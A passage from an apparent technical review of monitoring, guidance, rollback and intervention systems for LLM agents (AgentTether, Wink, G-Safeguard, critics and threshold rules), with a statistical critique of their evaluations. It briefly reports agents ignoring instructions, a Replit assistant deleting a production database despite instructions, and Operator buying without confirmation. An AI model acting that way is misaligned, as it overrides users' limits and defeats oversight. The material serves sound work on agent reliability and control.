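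The weight of each link depends on its type and falls by a fifth with each additional step of distance. Links between similar actions have the highest preset strength (0.95), followed by links to a step that returned an error (0.85). In the cheque run, both types would connect the second malformed deposit to the first, so RUPA would pass much of the first call's uncertainty on to the second.

Ma, Cao and colleagues tested the parts of RUPA on runs by the model MiniMax-M2.7 from three benchmarks. The full system had an average ROC-AUC of 0.718, compared with 0.678 without the graph and 0.681 with a random graph. They conclude that the gain comes from meaningful dependencies and not just from extra features.

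The RUPA paper doesn't describe how the random graph was built, so it is hard to tell what the comparison controls for. RUPA adds links partly based on whether the agent repeated itself or received an error, and repeats and errors are useful warning signs by themselves. If the random graph lost that information, RUPA's advantage might come from how many repeats and errors a run has rather than from which steps the links connect. A control that kept the number and type of links at each step would distinguish the two explanations.

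Zhao argues that the two findings are compatible because his control was stronger. In his τ-bench results, the real edges led randomly placed ones by 0.051 when he kept only the total number of edges the same. The lead shrank to 0.011 when he also kept the number of dependencies at each step. A researcher who ran only the first comparison would have reported that graph structure clearly helped.

RUPA's evaluation also lacks a run-length baseline, comparing RUPA only with five other ways of estimating uncertainty. On τ²-bench, RUPA scored 0.728 with MiniMax-M2.7, and simple counts scored 0.722 in Zhao's experiments. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the runs came from different models and Zhao's predictor was trained on runs labelled as successes or failures, which RUPA doesn't need. But they are close enough that Ma, Cao and colleagues should have tested run length on their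 own runs.

### Controls for a claim that graph structure helps

A developer who claims that a graph improves diagnosis or failure prediction can use the following checks:

- State the rule behind each kind of edge and how many edges are observed, declared or inferred. For a sample, check whether the later step really used the earlier one.
- Compare the method with run length alone, and let that baseline fit curves as well as straight lines. Then add simple counts of errors and repeated calls.
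- Give the method the same text, the same number of model calls and the same detectors without the edges. Otherwise, extra reading or a second attempt may explain the gain.
- Rewire the edges many times while keeping their types and the number of dependencies at each step. Report how often a rewired graph does as well as the real one.
- For localization, report the size of the flagged region and compare it with random regions of the same size. Include a rule that picks a step by its position in the run.
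- Keep runs of the same task on one side of the split between training and test data. Build the graph without using test labels, and try the method on a type of task that the training data doesn't contain.
- Replay a sample of runs from the named step, with and without the correction, and do the same for steps that a simpler method names. The graph has helped if its steps lead to more successes over the unedited replays than the simpler method's steps do.
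- Write down the main comparison and the size of the expected gain before looking at the results, and publish the outcome if the prediction fails.

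## Correcting an agent while it runs

### Why a correct diagnosis is not enough

An agent can fail again even after someone correctly diagnoses its first failure. The AgentTether team saw this with PROBE, an earlier system that diagnoses a failed run and turns the diagnosis into guidance, which is a set of short instructions added to the agent's context. In *Debugging the Debuggers*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested PROBE on 257 failed runs of software-repair, business-workflow and cloud-operations tasks. Two software engineers had sorted the failures into six causes without seeing PROBE's output. PROBE named the same cause as the engineers in 65% of the runs, but only 22% of the runs succeeded when the agent retried once with the guidance.

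| Cause of the failure | Failed runs | Cause named correctly | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little checking of results | 83 | 81 | 21 |
| Poor handling of tool errors | 47 | 20 | 3 |
| Wrong target or final state | 42 | 35 | 6 |
| Mistakes in producing or submitting the result | 35 | 12 | 15 |
| Repeating actions without progress | 26 | 6 | 5 |
| Unmet requirement in the software environment | 24 | 14 | 6 |
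| Total | 257 | 168 | 56 |

PROBE did best at recognising that an agent hadn't checked its work, but that label doesn't specify which check was missing or what it would have revealed. For all other causes combined, PROBE identified the right cause in only half of the runs. Tool errors were the hardest to repair because the agent often needed a new strategy, not just a local correction. In the submission category, repairs outnumbered correct diagnoses, so at least three runs succeeded after PROBE named the wrong cause. Luck probably explains few of the 56 repairs, since agents that received only the evaluator's feedback repaired 6 of the 257 runs.

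In the AgentTether paper, Zhao and colleagues argue that a diagnosis has to identify the decision that went wrong as well as the kind of failure, and that the agent has to keep following the diagnosis throughout the rerun. To test whether agents do, they examined 173 reruns in which the agent received guidance at the start and no further help. They extracted the concrete instructions from each piece of guidance, such as tools to avoid and actions to complete, and recorded the first step at which the agent broke one. The share of reruns in which the agent had not yet broken an instruction fell from 99% at first to 71% by step 5 and half by step 13. On Banking, it fell below half at step 8.

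They attribute the decline in compliance to the guidance slipping out of the agent's effective attention as more text accumulates after it. The measurements don't settle this. A rerun counts as non-compliant from its first violation onward, even if the agent corrects itself one step later, so the measured compliance rate can only fall. Gradual forgetting should make violations more frequent over time, but the reported figures imply that about 7% of the still-compliant reruns broke an instruction at each step up to step 5, and about 4% at each step from there to step 13. Reruns with the strictest guidance may have broken it early and left the compliant group, which could hide some forgetting. Whatever the reason, agents often broke an instruction given once at the start before the run ended.

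### Writing the guidance

AgentTether's analyst model returns a root cause, a turning point and some hints. A separate component rewrites these as guidance that identifies the failing action and the constraint the agent violated, but leaves out the exact values that would fix the problem. For example, the guidance may be to transfer money from an account that is eligible for savings, without specifying which one. The component merges overlapping hints to keep the guidance short and places it at the start of the next run's context.

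Leaving values out of the guidance makes the agent work out the answer from the current conversation instead of copying it from an earlier attempt. It also makes the experiments fairer, because the analyst sees evidence from the failed outcome check, and guidance that copied values from that evidence could give the agent the benchmark's answer.

PROBE's guidance has a more fixed form. It specifies what to revisit, what to do there, how to verify the result, and when to stop or hold back. In one cloud-operations task, users couldn't register because a configuration file pointed to the wrong port, and the agent submitted its work without testing registration. The guidance told the agent to check that file, compare the two port numbers, and correct any mismatch. To prevent another premature submission, it also told the agent to test registration and submit only after the test passed.

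PROBE doesn't write a corrective instruction if it can't trace the diagnosis to evidence in the run, or if the agent can't fix the problem, as in a platform outage. In those cases it offers only cautious reminders, such as running a check again. On average, the guidance added between 390 and 1,070 tokens to the agent's context, depending on the benchmark, and it took a median of three and a half minutes to produce.

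### Repair Memory

A second attempt can fix the original mistake but introduce another. Suppose the agent in the cheque run supplies the amount on its second attempt but never closes the Green account. If the guidance for the third attempt mentions only the closure, the agent may leave out the amount again.

AgentTether's Repair Memory is meant to prevent this. It records which instructions the agent has carried out successfully and which problems remain. AgentTether reads the record before writing new guidance and updates it after each rerun, so the next guidance can keep the amount in place while focusing on the closure. Fewer repairs succeeded when Zhao and colleagues removed this component. The record covers only repeated attempts at one task and doesn't carry lessons over to other customers. A wrong diagnosis may also stay on the list of unresolved problems and affect every later attempt.

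### The check, decide and inject loop

AgentTether observes the first run without intervening. If that run fails, AgentTether adds guidance and reruns the task up to three times, and it can supervise the agent during these reruns. The supervising software compares what the agent is doing with the active intent, which is the original task combined with the guidance. It makes this comparison after a tool has run but before the agent sees the result, and after the agent has written a message but before the system accepts it.

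The software checks for four kinds of problem:

- A loop is a repeated call to the same tool with identical arguments.
- Drift is an action that seems unrelated to the active intent. The software represents both as embeddings, lists of numbers that capture the meaning of a text, and measures how far apart they are. The threshold is 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.50 for ordinary ones and 0.55 for gathering information, so the software is most sensitive where a mistake could do the most damage. A language model called the verifier has to confirm drift in high-risk cases.
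- An expectation deviation is a missing corrective action or an unexpected destructive one. The software looks for the actions that the guidance or Repair Memory calls for by comparing tool names and selected arguments.
- Forgotten guidance is a correction that the agent still hasn't made after at least five steps and five tool calls, or when it is about to submit its work. The software then repeats the most relevant hint. It can repeat the same reminder once, and gives at most three reminders per run.

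After tool calls, the software smooths the drift scores so that one exploratory step doesn't trigger an intervention. With the published weight of 0.3, the usual formula is

mₜ = 0.3 dₜ + 0.7 mₜ₋₁,

where dₜ is the latest score and mₜ is the running average. Suppose the average is 0.20 and the next action scores 0.60. The new average is 0.32, below all three thresholds, so a single search for an irrelevant document doesn't interrupt the agent. But if the software smooths the scores of destructive actions in the same way, a single account closure with a score of 0.60 wouldn't count as drift either. Embeddings also capture the general meaning of an action better than its details. Closing the wrong account looks much like closing the right one, so the software has to catch that error by checking the arguments.

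The software intervenes only when it has a specific warning sign and either active guidance or a Repair Memory entry to support the correction. A cooldown between interventions prevents repeated reminders. If several responses are possible, the software chooses the least disruptive one. After the agent makes an expected change, such as posting a deposit, the software interrupts only to break loops. It stops intervening once the agent has completed every expected correction.

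The software can correct the agent in two ways. After a tool call, it adds a note to the tool's result, which the agent reads before its next decision. After the agent writes a message, the software can insert an artificial user message that sends the agent back to work. Zhao and colleagues reserve this stronger correction for messages that would lead the agent off course or end the run too soon. The agent may mistake the inserted message for the customer's own words, so the log should show where it came from.

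Neither form can stop a tool call, because the software examines a call only after the tool has run. If the agent closes the wrong account, the warning comes too late to prevent that, but it can still keep the agent from making the problem worse.

Adding supervision to guidance also raised the average time per initially failed task from 13.5 to 15.6 minutes, although the agent took slightly fewer turns. More tasks succeeded overall, but a few that guidance alone had repaired failed with supervision.

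### The cheque run under supervision

If the analyst correctly traces the failure of the $25 cheque run to the first malformed deposit, guidance that follows the rules above might be to include every required argument in `deposit_check`, take the amount from the customer's request, and close the account only after the deposit has posted. It would not include the $25 figure. Repair Memory would list both the deposit and the closure as unresolved.

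On the rerun, the agent calls `deposit_check` without the amount again. The tool returns an error, and the software examines it before the agent does. This is the first such call in the rerun, so there is no loop yet, and it is too early for a reminder. But the call lacks an argument specified in the guidance, so the software can add a note to the error, pointing the agent back to the customer's request. If the agent then repeats the identical call, the software can also flag a loop, provided the cooldown allows another intervention.

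The agent might instead tell the customer that something is wrong with the account information, as it concluded when it reflected on the first run. That message would end the search for the missing amount. The software could hold the message back, insert an artificial user message about the incomplete deposit, and let the agent continue.

Once the agent supplies the amount and the deposit posts, the software interrupts only to break loops. Zhao and colleagues don't specify how long this limit lasts. If it lasted for the rest of the run and the agent then forgot to close the account, the software wouldn't remind it. The run would fail, and Repair Memory would carry over closing the account to the next attempt as the only unresolved problem.

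Each attempt in the benchmark starts with a fresh copy of the bank's database, so AgentTether as tested improves the agent's performance on a task but doesn't undo the first attempt's changes to the data.

### Intervening in the first run

Meta's Wink is designed to help before a run has failed. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes its use with a coding assistant that serves thousands of developers. While the agent keeps working, a language model reads the trace at fixed intervals and looks for ignored instructions, unrequested changes, loops and repeated tool errors. If it finds one, Wink adds guidance, hidden from the developer, to the conversation after the agent's next action.

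The agent never waits for the observer, so the guidance can arrive late. Nanda and colleagues found cases where the agent had already recovered without it. Checking before every action would avoid this delay but slow down every run, including those where nothing is wrong.

In conversations with a single intervention, 91% of the agents recovered, meaning that a language model judged that the agent had made progress and had not repeated the misbehaviour in the next 15 steps. An agent could meet this standard without finishing the task correctly, and the figure includes agents that would have recovered anyway. A separate experiment gives a better idea of the effect of guidance. The observer found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched and in 15.1% when it also intervened.

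Agents can ignore guidance during a run, just as they can ignore guidance at the start. Four members of the team examined a sample of the agents that did not recover and found that 37% had ignored the instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a more serious case, in which an assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A message can influence an agent's next action, but the software has to be able to block actions that could be disastrous.

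### What an intervention can undo

| Intervention | What it can undo or prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the agent a message | Undoes nothing, but may prevent the next mistake | Monitoring time, and the agent may ignore it |
| Rolling back an action | Undoes a change if the earlier state is available and nobody outside has acted on the change | A reverse operation for each tool, and possible loss of later work |
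| Rerunning from a checkpoint | Restores the agent's context, and those parts of its environment that the checkpoint covers | Repeated steps, and possibly repeated payments or messages |
| Pausing for a person | Undoes nothing, but can prevent an action | Delay and a person's attention |
| Holding actions back until a final check | Prevents any action that the software hasn't yet released | Later steps can't rely on the real result |
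| Cutting links between agents | Prevents further messages from spreading an error | Loss of the agent's useful messages |

### Why a sent payment or message stays sent

An agent's context is easy to roll back because it is only text, so the software can delete everything after a chosen step. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) contrasts this with changes to the outside world, which the agent can reverse only in part. The paper sorts actions into four classes by how far they can be reversed. Reading a file changes nothing, so it needs no reversal. Creating a file can be undone exactly by deleting it. Booking a ticket can't be undone exactly, but the agent can compensate by cancelling the booking and paying a fee. The paper classes a settled payment as irreversible.

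*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone must have a full record of that state, whoever restores it must be able to do so without another person's help, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A sent message fails the last condition. The agent may be able to delete its own copy, and perhaps the recipient's, but the recipient may already have read the message and acted on it. If the agent tells a customer that an account has no monthly fee, and the customer opens the account for that reason, sending a second message to correct the first doesn't put the customer back where they were.

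A payment usually fails the second condition as well, because the money is now in someone else's account. The payer's bank can ask for it back, but the recipient may refuse or have already spent it. Even a full refund is a new payment, which arrives later and leaves both transactions on record.

Compensation can leave effects that still matter to the task. In the Banking task with the Bronze savings account, an agent that closed the account too early could open a replacement, but the closed account may still be on record and block the business checking application.

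The usual design for compensation is the saga pattern, which comes from databases. Each action has a compensating action, and after a failure the software runs these in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems for agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work. STRATUS saves checkpoints and uses an "Undo Agent" that keeps a list of the actions it may have to reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the right compensating action, because the model may invent one.

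Even a well-chosen compensating action can fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that it is a separate operation, which may lack permission or depend on something that has since changed. The paper also warns that an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. An error about a missing amount probably means that the bank rejected the deposit before processing it. But if the connection breaks during a valid deposit, the money may have arrived even though the agent received an error. The agent should then look up the deposit before retrying it or trying to reverse it.

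Undoing an agent's actions can also damage other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent created a database table and someone else later added a row to it. Removing the table returned the database to its original state but also deleted the row. With text files, they avoided this by merging the two versions when the edits were in different paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that when several agents work at once, reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

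The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory or state.

### Rerunning from a checkpoint

Restarting an agent from a checkpoint preserves the good steps before an error, as in DoVer's replays. However, the restart restores the agent's context without undoing its outside actions. If the agent made a payment after the checkpoint, its restored context has no record of it, and the agent may pay again. *Always-On Agents* lists such duplicates among the known failures of agents that restart. To prevent them, the software can keep a separate record of outside actions that survives the restart and check it before allowing another payment.

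Returning an agent to an earlier checkpoint discards more good work, but a later checkpoint may keep the error. Zhai and colleagues studied this trade-off in runs where users change their requirements partway through. Their rule returns the agent to the step just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new requirements and can't be exactly reversed. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the rule produced results about as good as starting over while discarding 14.6 times fewer steps.

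The rule is less suitable for correcting an agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent misreads a policy document in step 3 and, as a result, closes an account in step 9. Reading a document changes nothing outside the agent, so the rule would return the agent to step 8 with the misreading still in its context. To remove the mistake, the software has to restore the context from before step 3 and also deal with the closed account. This is one reason to locate the decisive error as well as the harmful action that followed.

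### Pausing, holding back and cutting links

Pausing an agent so that a person can approve an action avoids the need to undo it, but frequent pauses defeat the purpose of using an agent. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often agents would pause, using 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack. Their policy, which asks for approval before any action it doesn't classify as harmless or exactly restorable, would have paused the agents 1,904 times. This is about 1.6 pauses per run, or one for roughly every five tool calls. Nobody answered these requests, so the estimate doesn't include the time people would need or the risk that they would start to approve everything.

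Pausing the agent less often would require a reliable list of safe actions, which is hard to produce. When Sufi reviewed the classification of 148 tools with the help of an AI system, the result matched Sufi's own draft for only 75. Some of the disagreement was over whether to consider that an outsider might have noticed a change.

An agent may also fail to pause. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A pause is safer if the software that executes tool calls enforces it by blocking the action until a person approves it.

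The software can collect risky actions and release them together instead of interrupting a person at each one. In Chen, Dong and Liu's *Cordon* (2026), the agent makes local changes that the software can reverse, and the software holds the agent's outside actions until it has checked the whole sequence. It may then catch a payment that an earlier mistake made wrong before the money leaves the account. The approach is harder to use when the agent needs a real response to continue. In the cheque run, the account can't close until the deposit has posted, so the software would have to release the deposit first or simulate its effect.

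When several agents work together, software can also stop an error from spreading. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defends against attackers who plant false information or malicious instructions in some of the agents. After each round of conversation, it draws a graph with the agents as nodes and their messages as edges. A neural network then estimates how likely each agent is to be compromised, based on its own messages and those of its neighbours. In the next round, the software removes the suspicious agents' outgoing links, so their messages no longer reach the others.

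Cutting a link limits further damage but doesn't remove false information that other agents have already received and may be repeating, so G-Safeguard checks all the agents again after every round. Cutting a link can also deprive the group of information it needs. In the failed login from the MAST study, the phone agent knew the required username format, and cutting its messages would have made the login impossible. Wang and colleagues trained the network on simulated attacks, and an agent that has made a mistake may look quite different from one that is spreading false information on purpose.

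## Deciding whether to intervene at all

An intervention that corrects some runs can cause others to fail. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the year in which a radio variety show began. Without intervention, it immediately gave the correct answer, 1974. When a monitor intervened three times, the agent searched for several steps and answered 2004. Before enabling an intervention, a developer therefore needs to know whether it will correct more runs than it causes to fail.

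### The threshold rule

Suppose a developer runs each of N tasks twice, once unaided and once with the intervention, and sorts the tasks into four groups.

| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Fails unaided | A | C (recoveries) |
| Succeeds unaided | B (disruptions) | D |

The failure rate is p = (A + C)/N. The recovery rate, r = C/(A + C), is the share of would-be failures that the intervention saves. The disruption rate, d = B/(B + D), is the share of would-be successes that it spoils. The intervention adds C successes and removes B, so the success rate changes by

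(C − B)/N = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(r + d) > d, so intervention helps only if

p > d/(r + d).

Vasudev and colleagues tried this in a pilot with the agent Qwen-3-8B on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent does chores by typing commands. They estimated p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The threshold is 0.56/0.68 = 0.82, which is below the failure rate, and the expected gain is

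0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

The intervention spoiled more than half of the runs that would have succeeded, but there were so few of these that the recoveries outweighed them. If r and d stayed the same and the agent failed only 43% of the time, the result would be

0.43 × 0.12 − 0.57 × 0.56 = −0.268, a loss of about 27 points.

This second calculation is hypothetical. Qwen-3-8B does fail 43% of the time on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, but interventions there lowered its score by only 2 to 7 points. The recovery and disruption rates depend on the task as well as the agent, so a developer can't apply rates measured on one benchmark to another.

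The rule also treats a spoiled success as no worse than a missed rescue. If spoiling a success is k times as bad, the threshold rises to k·d/(r + k·d). With k = 2, the threshold in the ALFWorld pilot would be 0.90, so a failure rate of 0.89 would no longer justify intervening.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In their main experiments, Vasudev and colleagues used a critic, a small language model trained to estimate whether a run will fail. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on held-out examples. When it put the chance of failure above 60%, the software either rolled back the agent's latest action or kept the action and appended a warning that it might lead to failure. Each run allowed at most 15 actions and three interventions. The researchers tested four versions, combining each type of intervention with either the critic's raw scores or scores adjusted for overconfidence.

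Three agents were tested on 100 HotPotQA questions, 30 questions from the general-assistant benchmark GAIA, and 202 ALFWorld tasks. The table shows the success rate in percent without intervention and with the best-performing version of the intervention.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 54.7 | 18.9 → 14.5 | 5.8 → 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 14.7 → 15.8 |
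| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 38.5 | 46.7 → 16.7 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA, even with the least harmful version. On HotPotQA, the share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, because the agent got caught in rollback loops and ran out of steps. Vasudev and colleagues attribute GLM-4.7's better results partly to the adjusted scores, which cut its interventions by 71%. But GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3% even with raw scores and 2.5 interventions per question, so interventions also seem to disrupt it less.

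The clearest improvement was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld with appended warnings (one-sided p = 0.014). A simple correction for testing four versions would raise the p-value to 0.056. Rollback looked best in the pilot, where it gained 4.7 points, but it gained at most 2.1 on the full set.

A high failure rate doesn't guarantee that intervening will help, either. Qwen-3-8B failed 90% of the time when it had to write software patches in a single attempt, yet neither intervention helped. The agent had no later steps in which to use a warning, so the recovery rate was close to zero.

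The researchers also intervened at random, as often as the critic did, to test how much the critic's judgment mattered. Qwen-3-8B answered 49.0% of the HotPotQA questions correctly with random interventions, 51.0% with the critic and 57.0% with no interventions. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent at all. The critic's advantage over random intervention may be larger, since it averaged 54.7% with the same settings in the main experiments, but the agent still did better without it.

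All the disruptions on HotPotQA happened on questions that the unaided agent had answered correctly at step 0 or 1. A rollback at that point often made the agent drop a correct answer and start searching, which triggered more interventions. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend never intervening before step 2. Waiting longer can remove the benefit, though. When they allowed interventions only after step 5, Qwen-3-8B recovered to 53.0% on HotPotQA but lost its gain on ALFWorld, where it solved only 4.3% of the tasks, fewer than it did unaided.

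A critic with a high ROC-AUC can still interrupt many good runs, because ROC-AUC measures how well the critic ranks runs, not how many good runs it interrupts at a given threshold. In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs, the critic triggered at least three interventions in 78, although Qwen-3-8B failed only 42 of the questions unaided. At least 36 of the interrupted runs were therefore on questions that the agent answered correctly without intervention.

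### What a perfect critic could gain

A perfect critic would intervene only in runs that were going to fail. Its disruption rate would be zero and its gain would be p·r, so a low recovery rate would still limit the gain. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this maximum gain on HotPotQA and compared it with best-of-two selection, in which the agent finishes the task twice and a perfect judge picks the better result.

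| Agent | Points gained with a perfect critic | Points gained with a perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.0 | 11.0 |

The paper's text reports a gain of 11 to 17 points from selection, but its tables support only 6.7 to 11.0. Selection still has the higher ceiling for every agent, because nothing interferes with either run.

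A real judge would fall short of that ceiling. When two runs disagreed, the critic picked the right one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. Selection also requires a second run and a way to discard the worse result. An answer to a question is easy to discard, but a bank can't let an agent close a customer's account twice and choose between the attempts unless both take place in a copy of its systems.

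### How chance distorts the rates

The best-of-two results also show how much an agent's runs vary without intervention. Qwen-3-8B answers 57% of the questions correctly in one run and 68% in at least one of two. So the first run fails and the second succeeds on about 11 of every 100 questions, and the reverse happens about as often. Vasudev and colleagues counted 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions in one set of 100 questions with intervention, which is no more than two runs without intervention would probably produce. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports similar variation in GPT-4o-mini, where two identical runs disagreed on about 15% of labels even at temperature 0, which is supposed to minimise randomness.

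Chance changes in outcome inflate both r and d, although they cancel on average when a developer subtracts disruptions from recoveries. If an intervention had no effect, recoveries and disruptions would be equally common on average, so p·r would equal (1 − p)·d, and the threshold d/(r + d) would equal the failure rate p. A threshold slightly below the failure rate, such as 0.82 against 0.89 in the ALFWorld pilot, is therefore only weak evidence that the intervention helps.

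The pilot was also small. Its unaided success rate of 10.7% fits 16 successes in 150 runs, or three runs of each task. The reported rates would then mean 9 disruptions and 16 recoveries. If each of those 25 changes were equally likely to be a disruption or a recovery, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. With only 16 unaided successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%. The full set of tasks was even harder, with an unaided success rate of 5.8%.

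An appendix to the paper lists 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions for Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA and GAIA combined. That would mean a net gain, but the agent's success rate fell on both benchmarks. The appendix may be counting interventions instead of tasks. Either way, the counts are unsuitable for the threshold rule.

The experiments cover only small critics and simple interventions. The critic had 0.6 billion parameters, and a version with 14 billion, trained on the same limited data, was no more accurate. The appended warning didn't identify the mistake. When the agent's own model wrote a more specific warning, Qwen-3-8B's score on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without any warning. MiniMax-M2.1's score fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. A stronger model or an accurate diagnosis might produce better warnings, but extra detail alone didn't stop them from hurting performance.

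### Predicting whether help will work

A forecast of failure doesn't show whether anyone can still save the run. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this by replaying ALFWorld runs to a chosen step and trying three actions from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or quitting. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% and quitting in 48%. Adjusting the risk scores can't separate these cases, because states with the same score would still get the same treatment.

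They then trained a controller on the outcomes of such trials and tested it on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the expert. It handed over 35% of the tasks, and 45% succeeded. A controller that relied on failure scores handed over 48%, and only 37% succeeded. The agents were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a much stronger model could improve on them substantially. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the intervention was only a second check by the same model.

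In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also compare two continuations from the same state, which removes much of the chance variation between separate runs. They gave a Qwen3-14B agent outdated or missing observations and tested whether letting it look again would save the run. Their controller lets the agent look again at most once, after a minimum delay. It does so only if an error and a failure both seem likely and looking again seems more likely to help than harm. They chose its settings under a limit on how many runs with correct observations it could spoil. In 300 test runs, successes rose from 211 to 220, and the controller did not intervene in any run with correct observations. However, they inserted the errors deliberately, and naturally occurring ones may be harder to recognise.

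*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,403 errors in recorded runs on computer and web tasks, and found that the agents had corrected 725 of them on their own. On computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. The median correction took two steps on computer tasks and three on web tasks. These results are a good reason to wait a few steps before intervening, although some corrections took dozens of steps and the study didn't test any interventions.

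Waiting is a bad idea when the next action could do lasting damage. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses short, fixed programs to check a tool call's arguments against the database before the call runs. It reports that blocking a forbidden change can raise task success as well as safety, because the change might leave the database in a state the agent can't repair. Such a check interrupts only calls that break a stated rule, so it should spoil fewer good runs than intervening on a general prediction of failure, provided the rule is right.

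Software can also wait for several warning signs before it acts. In Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Learn then Bet*, a learned rule gives a value Xₛ of 1 at each suspicious step s, such as a repeated action that ends in a tool error, and 0 at every other step. The software multiplies the evidence at each step by

exp(λXₛ) / (1 − q + q·exp(λ)),

where q is a reference rate for suspicious steps in runs that need no help, and λ sets how strongly each sign counts. It intervenes when the product reaches 1/α, where α sets how readily it acts, but never before a fixed earliest step. With λ = 2, q = 0.1 and α = 0.05, for example, a suspicious step multiplies the evidence by 4.5 and an ordinary one by 0.61. One suspicious step is far from the required 20, but two in a row reach 20.3.

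Using this method to stop failing runs early saved 34% of the tokens on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software-repair tasks, and raised the share of correct outputs from 18.3% to 21.6%. The method's false-positive rate was 13.6%, so it also stopped about one in seven of the runs that needed no intervention.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for simulated robots that failed 11% to 14% of their tasks. If every alarm stops the robot and restarts the task, even a detector that spots each failure immediately is worth using only if it interrupts no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the successful runs. For one real monitor the limit was about 1%, but it interrupted 7%. Standard measures of detection accuracy and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of 15 comparisons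 showed that acting on their alarms was clearly better than never intervening.

### AgentTether's helped and hurt tasks

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of AgentTether's supervision by rerunning the same tasks with guidance alone and with both guidance and supervision. A task counts as helped if only the supervised agent solved it, and as hurt if only the agent with guidance alone did.

| Domain | Initially failed tasks | Helped | Hurt |
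|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Airline | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Banking | 83 | 13 | 3 |

McNemar's exact test, which they used for this comparison, considers only the tasks whose outcomes differ. Banking has 16 of these. If supervision made no difference, each would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3, in either direction, is

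2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560) / 2¹⁶ = 1,394 / 65,536 = 0.021.

The numbers in brackets are the ways to get 0, 1, 2 or 3 tasks on the smaller side. Zhao and colleagues tested three domains, which made it more likely that one would reach this level by chance. Multiplying the p-value by three to correct for this gives 0.064. Pooling the domains avoids the problem. Across all three, supervision helped 16 tasks and hurt 5, which gives a p-value of 0.027. This is fair but not strong evidence that supervision helps. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, supervision repaired a net 4 of 86 Banking tasks. Even if it hurt no tasks, the p-value would be 0.125.

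The threshold rule applies here too. Guidance alone left 44 of the 83 Banking tasks unsolved, so the failure rate p is 0.53. Supervision recovered 13 of those 44 (r = 0.30) and disrupted 3 of the other 39 (d = 0.08). The threshold is about 0.21, well below p.

The helped Banking tasks averaged 11.3 interventions, and the hurt ones averaged 29.3. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated warnings around a required action can make an agent revise its plan instead of going ahead. That may be right, but there were only three hurt tasks. Unsolved tasks also go through all three reruns, while solved ones stop early, so interventions had more time to accumulate in the hurt tasks. Failure may therefore have caused part of the difference.

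These results are consistent with the losses that Vasudev and colleagues found. Their critic monitored every first attempt, including many that were about to succeed. AgentTether does not intervene in first attempts, so it could not disrupt the 88 Retail, 36 Airline and 14 Banking tasks that succeeded on the first try. Nobody has measured how many of those tasks would have failed under its supervision. AgentTether also bases its corrections on the diagnosis of a complete failed run, and an agent that goes wrong on one rerun may get another rerun.

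If the Banking rates held for first attempts in Retail, the expected gain would be less than one point, because only 23% of those attempts failed. A slightly higher disruption rate would turn that gain into a loss. AgentTether doesn't supervise first attempts, so this is only an illustration.

### A procedure for deciding

1. Run a pilot on a random sample of the tasks the agent will face, in a test system where its actions have no outside effects. Run each task twice unaided and once with the intervention. The two unaided runs show how many outcomes change by chance.

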